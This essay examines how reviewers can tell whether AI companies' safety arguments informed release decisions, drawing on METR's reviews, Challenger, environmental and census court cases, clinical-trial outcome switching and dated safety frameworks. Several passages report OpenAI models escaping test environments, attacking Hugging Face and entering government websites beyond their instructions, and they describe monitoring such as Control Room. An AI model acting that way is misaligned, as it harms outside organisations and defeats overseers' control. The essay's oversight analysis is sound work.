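In the review of automated research, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Without such evidence, METR would also have asked for much more information and might have raised some of its objections to "critical", the grade for problems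 that would make it reject the conclusion.

METR's agreement doesn't prove that Anthropic had good enough reasons on launch day. It is better evidence that the model was safe to keep available in March or May. METR's own position resembles the warning sign, because its conclusion stayed the same while new reasons were added. But METR identifies the later evidence and explains how much depends on it, so anyone judging the February decision can leave that evidence out.

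### What METR could see and publish

For the sabotage reviews, Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages withheld from the public, and a draft of the Alignment Stress Testing team's internal review. It also answered more than two dozen questions. METR found all five redactions reasonable, although it thought Anthropic could have published some of what was in one of them. For the second project, METR received the survey questions, the summaries of the follow-up and some results of internal monitoring. METR does not list the minutes of the release decision or the employees' original messages among the material it received in either review.

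Anthropic could also veto the publication of either review. METR says the editorial control existed mainly to protect sensitive information, and that it led METR to rephrase one minor issue in the sabotage reviews. The veto covered more than sensitive information, and METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

A veto can mislead readers even if the company never uses it. If only favourable reviews can appear, the published ones will look more reassuring than the full set, and reviewers may soften their criticism to get it published. This is less of a worry here because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so outsiders might have noticed if a review never appeared. Anthropic also allowed publication of a review whose summary states that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

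thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not.

### The Challenger teleconference

In the Opus 4.6 reports, the conclusion stayed the same while some of the reasoning changed. By contrast, on the evening of January 27, 1986, the engineers who had studied the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets saw their company reverse its conclusion in about half an hour, with almost the same evidence.

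Morton Thiokol made the boosters, which came in segments with rubber seals called O-rings in the joints. The weather forecast for the next morning's launch was for unusual cold. In a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and Kennedy Space Center, Thiokol's engineers explained that rubber hardens in the cold and seals more slowly. On the coldest previous launch, with the seals at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had leaked past a primary O-ring. Thiokol recommended against launching with the seals any colder than that.

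Managers at Marshall attacked the reasoning. Lawrence Mulloy pointed out that gas had also escaped on a launch at 75°F, so the link with temperature was unclear. George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line. During the private discussion, the engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept objecting. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend the launch, and one of them, Joe Kilminster, signed a written rationale and faxed it that night.

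| Point | First recommendation | Signed fax |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Not with seals below 53°F | Proceed on January 28 |
| Effect of cold | Seals harden and take longer to seat | The same |
| Temperature data | A reason to stay within past experience | Not conclusive |
| Backup seal | Might fail to seal in the cold | Will seal if the first one doesn't |
| Engineers' objections | The basis of the recommendation | Not mentioned |

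The fax even acknowledged that the seals would be about 20 degrees colder than on the coldest earlier flight. It added that the primary seal could tolerate three times the erosion seen on that flight, but this margin came from existing data, and no test had finished during the break. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next day, and all seven people aboard died.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, concluded in 1986 that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". On this reading, the fax was a post hoc argument for a conclusion the managers had reached for commercial reasons. The commission also heard testimony that Thiokol's engineers, who were used to having to prove that a launch was safe, felt that night that they had to prove it was unsafe.

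The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers hadn't knowingly broken rules or gambled with lives to keep a schedule. Over several years, both engineers and managers had come to accept damage to the seals as normal, which she called the normalisation of deviance. NASA's reviews were routinely combative, and participants expected numbers. The engineers' argument was weak by those standards because they couldn't quantify the effect of cold and one of their own examples was a warm launch. Vaughan accepted that pressure to fly had shaped the whole organisation, but she thought it worked mostly through habits that people no longer noticed. If she is right, the fax recorded reasons that the managers had weighed in the private discussion, so it was closer to late documentation.

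Both readings fit the sequence of events. The records show a reversal without new data, which is suspicious, but people can change their minds because someone points out a flaw in their reasoning. Minutes of earlier reviews would be more useful for choosing between the readings. If Marshall had questioned recommendations to fly as harshly as it questioned this recommendation to wait, that would support Vaughan's reading. The testimony about the burden of proof supports the commission's, although it came from people who had lost the argument and then seen the disaster they feared.

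The commission's findings about who knew of the reversal are less open to dispute. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against launching in the cold, or that its engineers still objected. Someone who read only the final fax would have seen a contractor recommending launch. But Thiokol had also faxed NASA its earlier charts for the teleconference, so investigators could compare the two.

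Hardy's remark also helps explain why the pressure fell on Thiokol's recommendation. He had said he wouldn't launch against it, so it passed the counterfactual test, and anyone who wanted to launch had to get it changed. In an AI company, a reviewer should therefore look most closely at the drafts of whichever document could have stopped the release, since people have less reason to press for changes to the others.

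## Commitments made before the evidence was in

At the Challenger teleconference, Thiokol's engineers argued against a launch that NASA had already scheduled for the next morning. A launch date or a customer contract can put similar pressure on the people writing an AI company's safety argument, and their drafts may never mention the date or contract. A reviewer has to find such commitments in other records and put them on one timeline with the evidence, the argument, the approval and the release.

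### Building the timeline

An executive who would like to launch a model before the summer has a preference, and can give it up without consequence. Once staff are working towards June 10, the company has a plan, and changing it causes some inconvenience. If the company then signs a contract that penalises late delivery, it has made a commitment, because delaying the launch has become expensive.

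The safety team may not have these records, so a reviewer may have to ask the sales and legal departments for customer contracts, the press office for invitations, and the finance department for what the company told investors about launch dates.

Suppose the earlier invented release on June 10 had this background:

| Date | Event | Kind of event | Cost of a month's delay from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
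| February 12 | The executive e-mails a colleague that she hopes to launch before the summer | Preference | Nothing |
| March 16 | The product schedule gives June 10 as the launch date | Plan | $0.2 million |
| May 11 | The company signs a contract that penalises late delivery | Commitment | $3.2 million |
| June 2 | The hacking test ends with a score of 6% | Evidence | $3.2 million |
| June 3 | Staff finish the safety argument | Argument | $3.2 million |
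| June 4 | The executive reads the result and approves the launch | Approval | $3.2 million |
| June 10 | The model becomes available | Release | Too late to delay |

Each entry needs a source and, if the date is uncertain, the earliest and latest days the event could have happened. The reviewer should also record when the approver first saw each piece of evidence, and who could have cancelled each commitment, on what grounds and with what consequences.

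The last column shows why the order matters. Suppose the executive considers only money. After a failing score, she would believe that launching on time carried an extra 2% chance of an incident costing $100 million, an expected loss of $2 million, and that a month's delay would let engineers fix the problem. In April, the delay would have cost $0.2 million, so she would have delayed. On June 4 it would cost $3.2 million, so she would launch despite the same score.

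Real executives don't decide so mechanically. This one had also promised in writing to postpone the launch if the score exceeded 20%, and she might keep that promise or worry about the people an attack would harm. But a reviewer who knows about the contract has reason to ask how firm the promise was.

The contract's wording matters as much as its date. If the contract lets the company deliver late without penalty when the model fails a safety test, delay again costs $0.2 million, and the executive can respond to the score almost as freely as in April.

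### The whale-hunting agreement

American environmental law has long dealt with studies that officials write after making up their minds. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency must examine the environmental effects of a major project. It often begins with a short environmental assessment. If the effects could be significant, it must write a much longer impact statement; otherwise it issues a finding of no significant impact. Regulations under the act used to require agencies to prepare an impact statement early enough that it "will not be used to rationalize or justify decisions already made".

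The leading dispute about timing concerned the Makah, a tribe in Washington State who had hunted whales for about 1,500 years. They stopped in the 1920s because commercial whaling had almost wiped out the gray whale. After the whales recovered, the tribe asked the federal government to help it obtain a quota of up to five whales a year from the International Whaling Commission. *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), an opinion by the appeal judge Stephen Trott, set out what followed. In the table, NOAA is the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the agency that dealt with the request.

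| Date | Event | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Officials agree to "work with" the Makah | Preference |
| January 1996 | A NOAA official tells colleagues that the agencies have agreed to support the request | Plan |
| March 22, 1996 | NOAA signs an agreement to propose a quota and help manage the hunt | Commitment |
| June 1996 | The United States proposes the quota, then withdraws it for lack of votes | Action on the commitment |
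| June 1997 | Opponents complain that nobody has assessed the environmental effects | Objection |
| August 22, 1997 | The agencies publish a draft assessment | Evidence and argument |
| October 13, 1997 | NOAA signs a new agreement with the tribe | Renewed commitment |
| October 17, 1997 | The agencies finish the assessment and find no significant impact | Argument and approval |
| October 18, 1997 | The Whaling Commission's annual meeting opens the way to a quota | Outside approval |
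| April 6, 1998 | NOAA issues a quota that allows the Makah to hunt | Release |

The court ruled two to one that the agencies had done the assessment too late, although it came almost six months before the 1998 quota and the order would seem right to a reviewer who looked only at those two records. The majority placed the "point of commitment" in March 1996, more than a year before the draft. If NOAA had later found significant effects, it might have had to break its contract. Trott noted that NOAA could have avoided this by making its promise conditional on a favourable environmental finding.

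He also thought it "highly likely" that the commitment had slanted the assessment. The assessment described the decision as whether to support the Makah, although NOAA had promised its support the year before. It also warned that any sign of withdrawing that support would probably cause a controversy between the tribe and the United States. The court ordered the agencies to suspend the agreement and write a new assessment, and said they would have to prove the new one was objective if the case came back.

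Trott accepted that an agency may discuss a project and even name its preferred course before finishing the environmental study. In his view, NOAA went wrong by signing a contract that limited what it could do if the study found problems.

In dissent, Judge Andrew Kleinfeld accepted that an assessment must come before any irreversible commitment, but he didn't think the contract was one. The tribe still needed the Whaling Commission's approval, which looked unlikely in 1996, and then domestic regulations before it could hunt. The 1997 agreement no longer obliged NOAA to write those regulations. The government could therefore have backed out, even if the Makah had regarded that as a betrayal.

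The two judges disagreed partly about what makes a commitment hard to back out of. Kleinfeld looked at whether the government was legally free to stop the hunt, while Trott also considered how hard it would be for officials to disappoint a partner they had worked with for two years. A reviewer of an AI release needs both kinds of information, because a company may have an undisputed right to cancel a launch that its managers would find very hard to cancel.

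Kleinfeld also objected that the majority had identified no flaw in the assessment itself. He warned that if courts held recorded preferences against agencies, officials would move them "off the written record into the land of winks and nods". AI companies would have the same incentive if reviewers treated every e-mail about a launch date as a sign of bad faith. Trott's opinion allows agencies to have preferences, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

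Kleinfeld argued that a late study can still be useful because it informs a project's opponents and may lead the agency to modify the project. The dates give this some support. NOAA signed the October 1997 agreement seven weeks after publishing the draft assessment. Unlike the 1996 agreement, it confined the hunt to the open ocean, apparently so that the tribe would take migrating whales rather than those that stay near the coast all year. The draft, or the public comments on it, may have influenced where the tribe could hunt even though the government had already decided to support the hunt.

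The agencies later produced another assessment that found no significant impact. The same appeal court rejected it too, according to the Associated Press' *Tribe Dealt Legal Setback on Whaling* (2002), because it hadn't adequately examined the effect on local whales or the precedent for hunts elsewhere. The agencies may have reached the same conclusion because of a lasting bias, or because they sincerely believed that a few whales wouldn't matter. This time the judges could point to gaps in the analysis, as Kleinfeld had wanted in 2000, so they didn't have to infer a bias from the dates.

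### The stricter test

A different appeal court requires more to find that an agency decided the outcome in advance. In *Forest Guardians v. United States Fish and Wildlife Service*, Judge Jerome Holmes (2010) considered a plan to release captive-bred northern aplomado falcons in New Mexico. The birds had been absent from the area for decades, but a wild pair raised three chicks there in 2002. Forest Guardians, a conservation group, wanted the falcons to return naturally under full legal protection. It argued that the Fish and Wildlife Service had decided on the release before completing its environmental analysis.

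The court rejected the claim. Under its test, an agency has predetermined the result only if it has irreversibly committed itself to a plan that depends on the environmental analysis coming out a certain way. It isn't enough that the agency wanted a particular answer or published a detailed proposal, which agencies have to do if they want useful comments. The service announced its falcon proposal and a draft assessment together in February 2005 and published the final rule in July 2006, so it had seventeen months to change its mind.

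Hardly any AI company would fail this standard before the day of release, because it could still pay a penalty for late delivery, cancel a press event and apologise to its customers. The release itself is sometimes irreversible, since a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can't recall every copy. In the invented case, the $3.2 million cost of delay wouldn't satisfy Holmes's test, though it might have troubled Trott, because postponing the launch would breach a contract.

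Courts have good reason to set a high bar for finding predetermination, because such a finding can overturn a government decision. A reviewer who wants to know how freely an executive could respond to bad news can answer in degrees rather than yes or no, treating a small penalty as weak evidence of pressure and a ruinous one as strong evidence.

Environmental law has changed since both rulings. Congress amended the act in 2023, and in 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations, including those that Trott relied on and the sentence about rationalising decisions already made. The Supreme Court also ruled that year, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, that judges must give agencies substantial deference over their environmental studies. Agencies must still study the effects of major projects, but an opponent citing the whale case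 now has less regulatory text to rely on, and a court might well side with NOAA today. Neither ruling bound private companies, but both remain useful to a reviewer for their reasoning about when a commitment leaves too little room for evidence.

### The census question

Officials can also settle on an outcome without signing anything. Wilbur Ross, who oversaw the U.S. census as Secretary of Commerce, did so when he decided that the 2020 census should ask everyone whether they were citizens. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the sequence of events in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the census dispute that Lawfare compared with the end of the DACA programme.

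| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | About a week after taking office, Ross starts taking steps towards a citizenship question |
| March 2017 | Ross sends Congress the list of planned census subjects, without citizenship |
| During 2017 | His staff try to get a request for the data from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office in the Justice Department, and fail |
| Later in 2017 | Ross contacts the Attorney General, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division becomes interested |
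| December 2017 | The Justice Department formally asks for the question, to help enforce the Voting Rights Act |
| March 2018 | Ross announces the question in a memo and says he is acting on that request |
| June 2018 | The government gives a court the papers behind the decision, followed by a second memo from Ross |
| Later in 2018 | The government adds more than 12,000 pages |
| June 27, 2019 | The Supreme Court rejects the explanation |

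In the first set of papers, the Justice Department made a request in December, the Census Bureau analysed several ways to meet it, and Ross chose one in March. He rejected the Bureau's recommendation to use existing government records, explaining that they were missing for more than 10% of the population. A reviewer with only these papers would probably have concluded that the request had led to the decision.

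Ross's second memo undermined this account. He wrote that he had begun considering the question in early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would support and request it. The original file was in the right order, but it started about ten months after he began considering the question. The states and organisations suing him argued that the file must be incomplete, and the trial court ordered the government to complete it.

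The extra material included e-mails about the search for a department to make the request. Ross's director of policy didn't know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The two offices he approached first don't enforce the Voting Rights Act. After they failed to help, he asked whether Ross could add the question without a request. The Civil Rights Division showed interest only after Ross himself spoke to the Attorney General.

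The Supreme Court also considered the Justice Department's conduct once it became involved. Commerce staff and advisers had contributed heavily to its letter. The letter specifically asked for a census question, although a department that simply needed better data would normally have left the method open. The Justice Department then declined the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting the data. These facts persuaded the Court that the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived".

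The failed approaches are especially informative for the counterfactual test. When two offices did not make the request, Ross's staff looked for a third. They probably would have kept looking if the Civil Rights Division had also refused. The letter therefore gave a reason for the decision but had little influence on it.

The Court didn't object to Ross having wanted the question from the start, calling it "hardly improper" for the head of an agency to arrive with policy preferences, sound out other departments and ask lawyers to find a legal basis for them. Government decisions routinely have unstated political reasons too, and a court can't reject a stated reason just because others existed. But Ross had given only one reason, and the records indicated that it had played almost no part in his decision. The early e-mails would have hurt his case much less if he had openly said that he wanted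 citizenship data for several purposes, and if the Voting Rights Act had really been one of them.

The votes show that the Court judged whether the reason was genuine separately from whether it was good enough. According to Willamette Law Online's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts and four colleagues upheld the decision as adequately supported by the evidence. Roberts and the other four justices then held that Ross's explanation was contrived. Roberts therefore thought the argument was good enough to justify the question but wasn't what had led to it.

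Justice Clarence Thomas and two other justices thought the evidence of pretext was far too weak. Thomas said the majority couldn't identify any improper step and was relying on a general impression that something was wrong. He feared that opponents of any decision could now go through officials' e-mails and accuse them of hiding their motives. An AI company could raise the same objection, since almost any release file will contain messages from people who are eager to launch. But the majority relied on a series of facts about where the request came from, who helped to write it and what happened afterwards, which is much stronger evidence than a few eager messages.

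Ross had made no commitment that would satisfy the falcon test, because he could have dropped the question at any time before the forms went to the printer. In an earlier appeal over whether Ross had to testify, the government argued for a standard closer to that test. According to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. U.S. District Court*, it argued that judges shouldn't probe an official's thinking without evidence that he disbelieved the stated reasons, "irreversibly prejudged the issue" or acted on a forbidden basis. In its 2019 ruling, the Court asked whether the explanation matched the records and didn't require proof that Ross could no longer change course.

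The ruling had a large practical effect because the Court sent the decision back to the department on June 27, 2019, and the Census Bureau needed to finalise the form by the end of that month. The Court left open whether a better explanation could justify the question, but the 2020 census went ahead without it.

Something similar could happen in an AI company. Suppose an executive decides in March to launch a model in June and asks her product staff to find a safety team that will recommend it. Two teams decline. A third agrees in May and sends her a memo that the product staff mostly wrote. In June she approves the launch "on the safety team's recommendation". If the safety file begins with the memo, the argument will appear to have informed the decision.

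To detect this, the reviewer has to start the timeline before the first document in the file. She can ask who suggested the memo, whether anyone had approached other teams, and whose names appear in the version history of the early drafts. She can also look for signs that the safety team cared about the answer. A team that was really worried about hacking would normally want to discuss other safeguards or a smaller release, whereas the Justice Department showed no interest in alternatives.

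The people who made the decision may also choose which documents go into the file. In the whale case, the agencies gave the court 172 documents, 17 of them partly blacked out. Their opponents learned through a freedom-of-information request that there were more records. Outsiders can't make such a request to a private AI company, so they depend on regulators, lawsuits, employees and journalists.

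### Release dates at OpenAI

The best public evidence about release dates at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, comes from employees and journalists. In an article that the Indian outlet DT Next republished in September 2026, the New York Times reported that two employees had e-mailed top executives months earlier to say the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. OpenAI's models later broke out of their testing environments and attacked organisations including the AI company Hugging Face.

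Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told the Times that the company was committed to safety, took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but recognised "a need to move faster". His published comments don't address the exchange about release dates.

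The e-mails are good evidence that the schedule affected the tests, because executives gave it as a reason before anyone knew that the models would escape. The Times saw the messages, though the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from anonymous employees. But the employees were worried about how OpenAI supervised its tests, and the executives' answer doesn't show what they would have done with a bad result. They may have hurried the tests because they needed the results before deciding, or because the tests were a formality that had to be finished by the launch date.

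To choose between these explanations, a reviewer would have to know which models and dates the executives had in mind, and whether OpenAI had promised those dates to anyone. She could then look for a bad test result that came in before the model's release. If the company postponed the release or added safeguards in response, the result still mattered despite the hurry. If the date stayed the same and the result disappeared from later drafts, the employees' worry would apply to the decision as well as the tests.

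OpenAI did give up a planned release date later that year. It had intended to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra as early as October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reports that it dropped this plan after internal tests of the model's honesty and of whether it stayed within the scope of its instructions. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She said it had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

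The company could therefore still change its planned October date. The delay looks like one of the safety-driven changes that Gomez and colleagues want auditors to look for. OpenAI announced it on September 28, the day before its annual conference for software developers, where a new model would have been an obvious centrepiece. That suggests the company was willing to accept a setback, though probably a smaller one than missing a publicly promised date would have been. Beaumont mentions no such promise.

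Other events also gave OpenAI reasons to delay the release. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. The heads of AI companies were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, and the industry was under pressure to answer for the misuse of its models. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions would have been awkward that week, even for a company that cared little about the test results. The tests may have been enough to stop the release, or they may have mattered only because of these other events.

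The two episodes are compatible, because the company may have become more cautious between them. The executives' reply about release dates came months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came after it. The later delay shows that OpenAI has given up a date for safety reasons at least once, but it is little evidence of how executives treated the earlier models. For those, a reviewer would still need the results available before each launch and the approvals that followed.

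OpenAI returned to the subject in a statement on November 18. According to the business publication Inc. Russia, the company said it had temporarily stopped training some systems and had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because developers needed more time to bring it up to internal safety standards. The statement also described a new system, Control Room, that lets staff monitor the computing tasks models carry out inside the company and halt them if they detect a threat.

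The statement came seven weeks after the delay, but it gives essentially the same reason Jain gave in September. That is reassuring, because a company that had acted for some other reason might have found a better explanation by then. Under the American courts' rule on late reasons, the statement would count as a fuller explanation of the original reason. The test results, together with a record of the standard the model failed and the date OpenAI set it, would be stronger evidence that this reason was the real one.

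The statement also describes a delay, whereas DT Next had reported only that OpenAI would not release the model. If OpenAI later releases GPT-6.1 Astra, reviewers can follow up on the September finding by checking whether the company ran a new test, before approving the release, of whether the model stays within its instructions. If it did not, the September delay would look more like a response to that week's events.

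The public delay also doesn't cover the model's use inside OpenAI. Daily Sabah, summarising a November investigation by the news site Axios, reports that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that executives would put profit before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, while an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A timeline for GPT-6.1 Astra would need to list the approval of staff access separately, with the evidence for it, and that decision may have come well before the tests that stopped the public release.

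## Standards changed after the results were known

A company that gets a bad test result shortly before a launch can delay the launch or change the standard. In the first invented release, the executive had told staff in writing that a score above 20% would postpone the launch. Suppose the model scores 23% and she raises the limit to 25%. The model now passes, but the pass is not evidence about the model, because she could have set the new limit above any score.

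### Why a late choice weakens a test

A changed limit is easy to spot if the old one is in writing, but it is harder to tell whether a company chose among several reasonable criteria after seeing the results. Staff could judge a hacking test by the model's success on all tasks, on the hardest tasks, within an hour, without hints or in its worst run. If the company doesn't choose a criterion beforehand, it can use whichever one the model passes.

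Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing any one criterion by luck. If the criteria are independent, its chance of passing at least one of five is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41%.

With ten criteria, the chance is 65%. Real criteria overlap, so the increase would usually be smaller, and there would be no increase if the criteria always agreed.

Suppose a safe model passes any one criterion 90% of the time, a dangerous model passes 10% of the time, and results on different criteria are independent. If staff choose one criterion in advance, a safe model is nine times as likely as a dangerous one to pass it. If they can instead choose from five after seeing the results, a safe model almost always passes at least one, and a dangerous model does so 41% of the time. A safe model is then only about 2.4 times as likely to pass, although the test and the scores are the same. Readers could correct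 for this if they saw all five results, but a published argument may contain only one.

### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Medicine has the best-developed method for detecting such choices. A clinical trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths within a year or blood pressure at six weeks. If researchers choose which ones to report after seeing the data, they can make a chance result look like the effect of a drug. They are therefore supposed to list their outcomes in a public, time-stamped registry before the trial starts, so anyone can compare the entry with the published article.

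In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. For each trial, a researcher looked for a protocol, the trial's detailed plan, dated before the trial began. If none was public, the researcher used the last stored version of the registry entry from before the trial began. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior colleague then repeated it. Assessing each trial took one to seven hours.

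The researchers running the trials had specified 97 primary outcomes, which are the main measures of whether a treatment works, and 818 secondary ones. The articles left out 19 of the primary outcomes and 367 of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without saying that they were new. Only nine trials needed no correction. The team wrote to the journals about the other 58:

| Journal | Trials | New outcomes not declared | Letters sent | Letters published |
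|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 32 | 5 | 5 |
| British Medical Journal | 3 | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) | 13 | 53 | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 192 | 20 | 16 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 63 | 20 | 0 |

All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. The New England Journal replied that it had never required authors to comply. It also said that it lacked space for every outcome, although its authors had reported 63 new ones. JAMA said that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries. Goldacre and colleagues judged that most of the replies from trial authors printed in The Lancet showed further misunderstandings of the rules.

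The editors of Annals objected that researchers can't design a perfect trial at the outset, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They were right that plans sometimes need to change. But CONSORT allows changes if researchers declare and explain them in the article, and the team counted every declared change as correct reporting. The team followed the same rule when it added two unplanned measures at the end of its own study, identifying them and explaining why it added them.

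The team was judging criticism of its own work, so its account of the dispute isn't neutral. But it published all its data sheets and correspondence, which let the journals and trial authors look for mistakes. It learned of two errors among 756 discrepancies.

### What a registry history can show

A trial registry's stored versions can show that an outcome reported in the article was missing from the registry before the trial started, but not what the researchers knew when they made the change. If nobody yet knew which patients had received the drug, researchers could replace a poor measure halfway through the trial without knowing which choice would favour the drug. The same edit made after they had seen the results would deserve much more suspicion, but the registry might look the same.

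Registry entries can also be vague or inconsistent. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol, so a researcher could later claim to have followed any of the three.

A switch also doesn't prove that someone was trying to improve the result. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review of 27 studies, eight of which examined whether switching had favoured statistically significant results. It had in half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often couldn't see all the outcomes the researchers had measured.

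Commercial funding isn't a reliable sign of outcome switching either. In *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints*, Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017) found switching in 39 of 216 cancer trials. The odds of switching were about 78% lower in trials with for-profit funding. Drug companies may switch less because they expect regulators to check their plans, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

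### When a later standard is better

AI developers have a stronger case for changing standards than most trial researchers, because a trial may test the same drug for a few years while the abilities of AI models change within months. A test that was hard last year may be trivial now, or its answers may have appeared online. A company would compromise safety if it kept a bad test just because it had chosen it early.

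The difficulty is that a company under pressure can offer the same defence. Three questions help to separate the cases:

- Did the company make the change before it knew the result?
- Did it publish the change with its reasons, and keep the old text available?
- Has it applied the new standard to cases where the change was unwelcome?

Suppose the model solves 23 of the 100 tasks in the hacking test, which is over the 20% limit. Staff then discover that the answers to ten of the tasks were online during its training, and that it solved eight of those ten. Without them, it scores 15 of 90, or 17%, and passes. The scoring changed after the result was known, but for a good reason. An older model, trained before the answers appeared, had passed with 19 of 100 and solved none of the ten. Its new score is 19 of 90, or 21%, so it fails. A company that rescored both models and dealt with the older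 one's failure would be much more believable than one that rescored only the new model.

Deleting a requirement can't pass this last check, because it never leads to a result the company doesn't want. A reviewer can instead ask whether the company also acted on its reasoning when that meant more work. For example, if it drops a safeguard because another danger matters more, it should be doing more about that danger. A stricter standard needs less scrutiny on this point, since it makes the company's own models less likely to pass.

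The safest course after a late change is to report the result under both the old and new standards, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the change.

### Dated versions of AI safety frameworks

AI developers have no equivalent of the trial registry, but several publish dated versions of their safety frameworks. A reviewer can compare each version with the last and look for test results or releases nearby:

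| Date | Change to the framework | Nearby result or release |
|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic lengthens the interval between evaluations from three months to six | Its latest evaluations were three days late |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk | It releases its o3 and o4-mini models the next day |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic excludes more kinds of insider from a security standard | It releases Claude Opus 4 on May 22 |
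| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic gives up its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do | On February 10, it says one threshold is getting harder to rule out |
| April 2 and July 8, 2026 | Anthropic redefines its threshold for automated research | On November 10, it says it has met the threshold |
| August 18, 2026 | News that OpenAI is rewriting its framework | On September 1, it says a model has reached the highest cyber level |

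Nearly every row lacks the date when staff first knew the result. The release date gives only an upper bound, because most testing happens before release. A framework also covers successive models, so the same version may have been written after one model's results were known but before the next model's were.

### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic disclosed the late evaluations itself, in the same update that lengthened the interval, and explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. It also admitted that some evaluations hadn't been designed to establish a required safety margin, and it removed that requirement because nobody could yet predict such margins precisely. In both cases the company relaxed a standard after missing it, and that order should worry a reviewer. But it published the lapses and its reasons, and the evaluations were only three days late.

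Another change in that version matters more for this kind of comparison. According to the list of changes in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped using tests specified in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each danger threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests change often. Those are good reasons, but the change also removed the list of tests that outsiders could have compared with the published results, as the COMPare team did with trials.

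In May 2025 Anthropic changed ASL-3, a set of safeguards that includes protection against model theft. The standard already didn't require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and Anthropic extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated those safeguards. By then it probably knew how well its security would meet the old wording, though it hasn't published an assessment that would settle this.

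Anthropic explained that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to the risk. But a single thief could publish the model and give everyone an unguarded copy, which weakens this argument. Nothing in the explanation depends on facts about Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic had issued another version of the policy on March 31, so a reviewer should ask what it learned in the following six weeks. A record of the insider argument from before March would help Anthropic's case, and a security review from early May that found it could not meet the old standard would hurt it.

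Version 3.0, of February 2026, made a much larger change. The previous version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2.2 (2025), called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI explains that Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry because, it argues, if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In version 3.4, Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

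On that account, Anthropic changed its policy before the situation the change was meant for arose. But a company can often anticipate a result. Two weeks before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the threshold that the Opus 4.6 staff survey concerned. The old policy also had a higher threshold, for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress, and required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards or pause if a model reached it. Under version 3.4, the strongest security measures for that level are recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic commits to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

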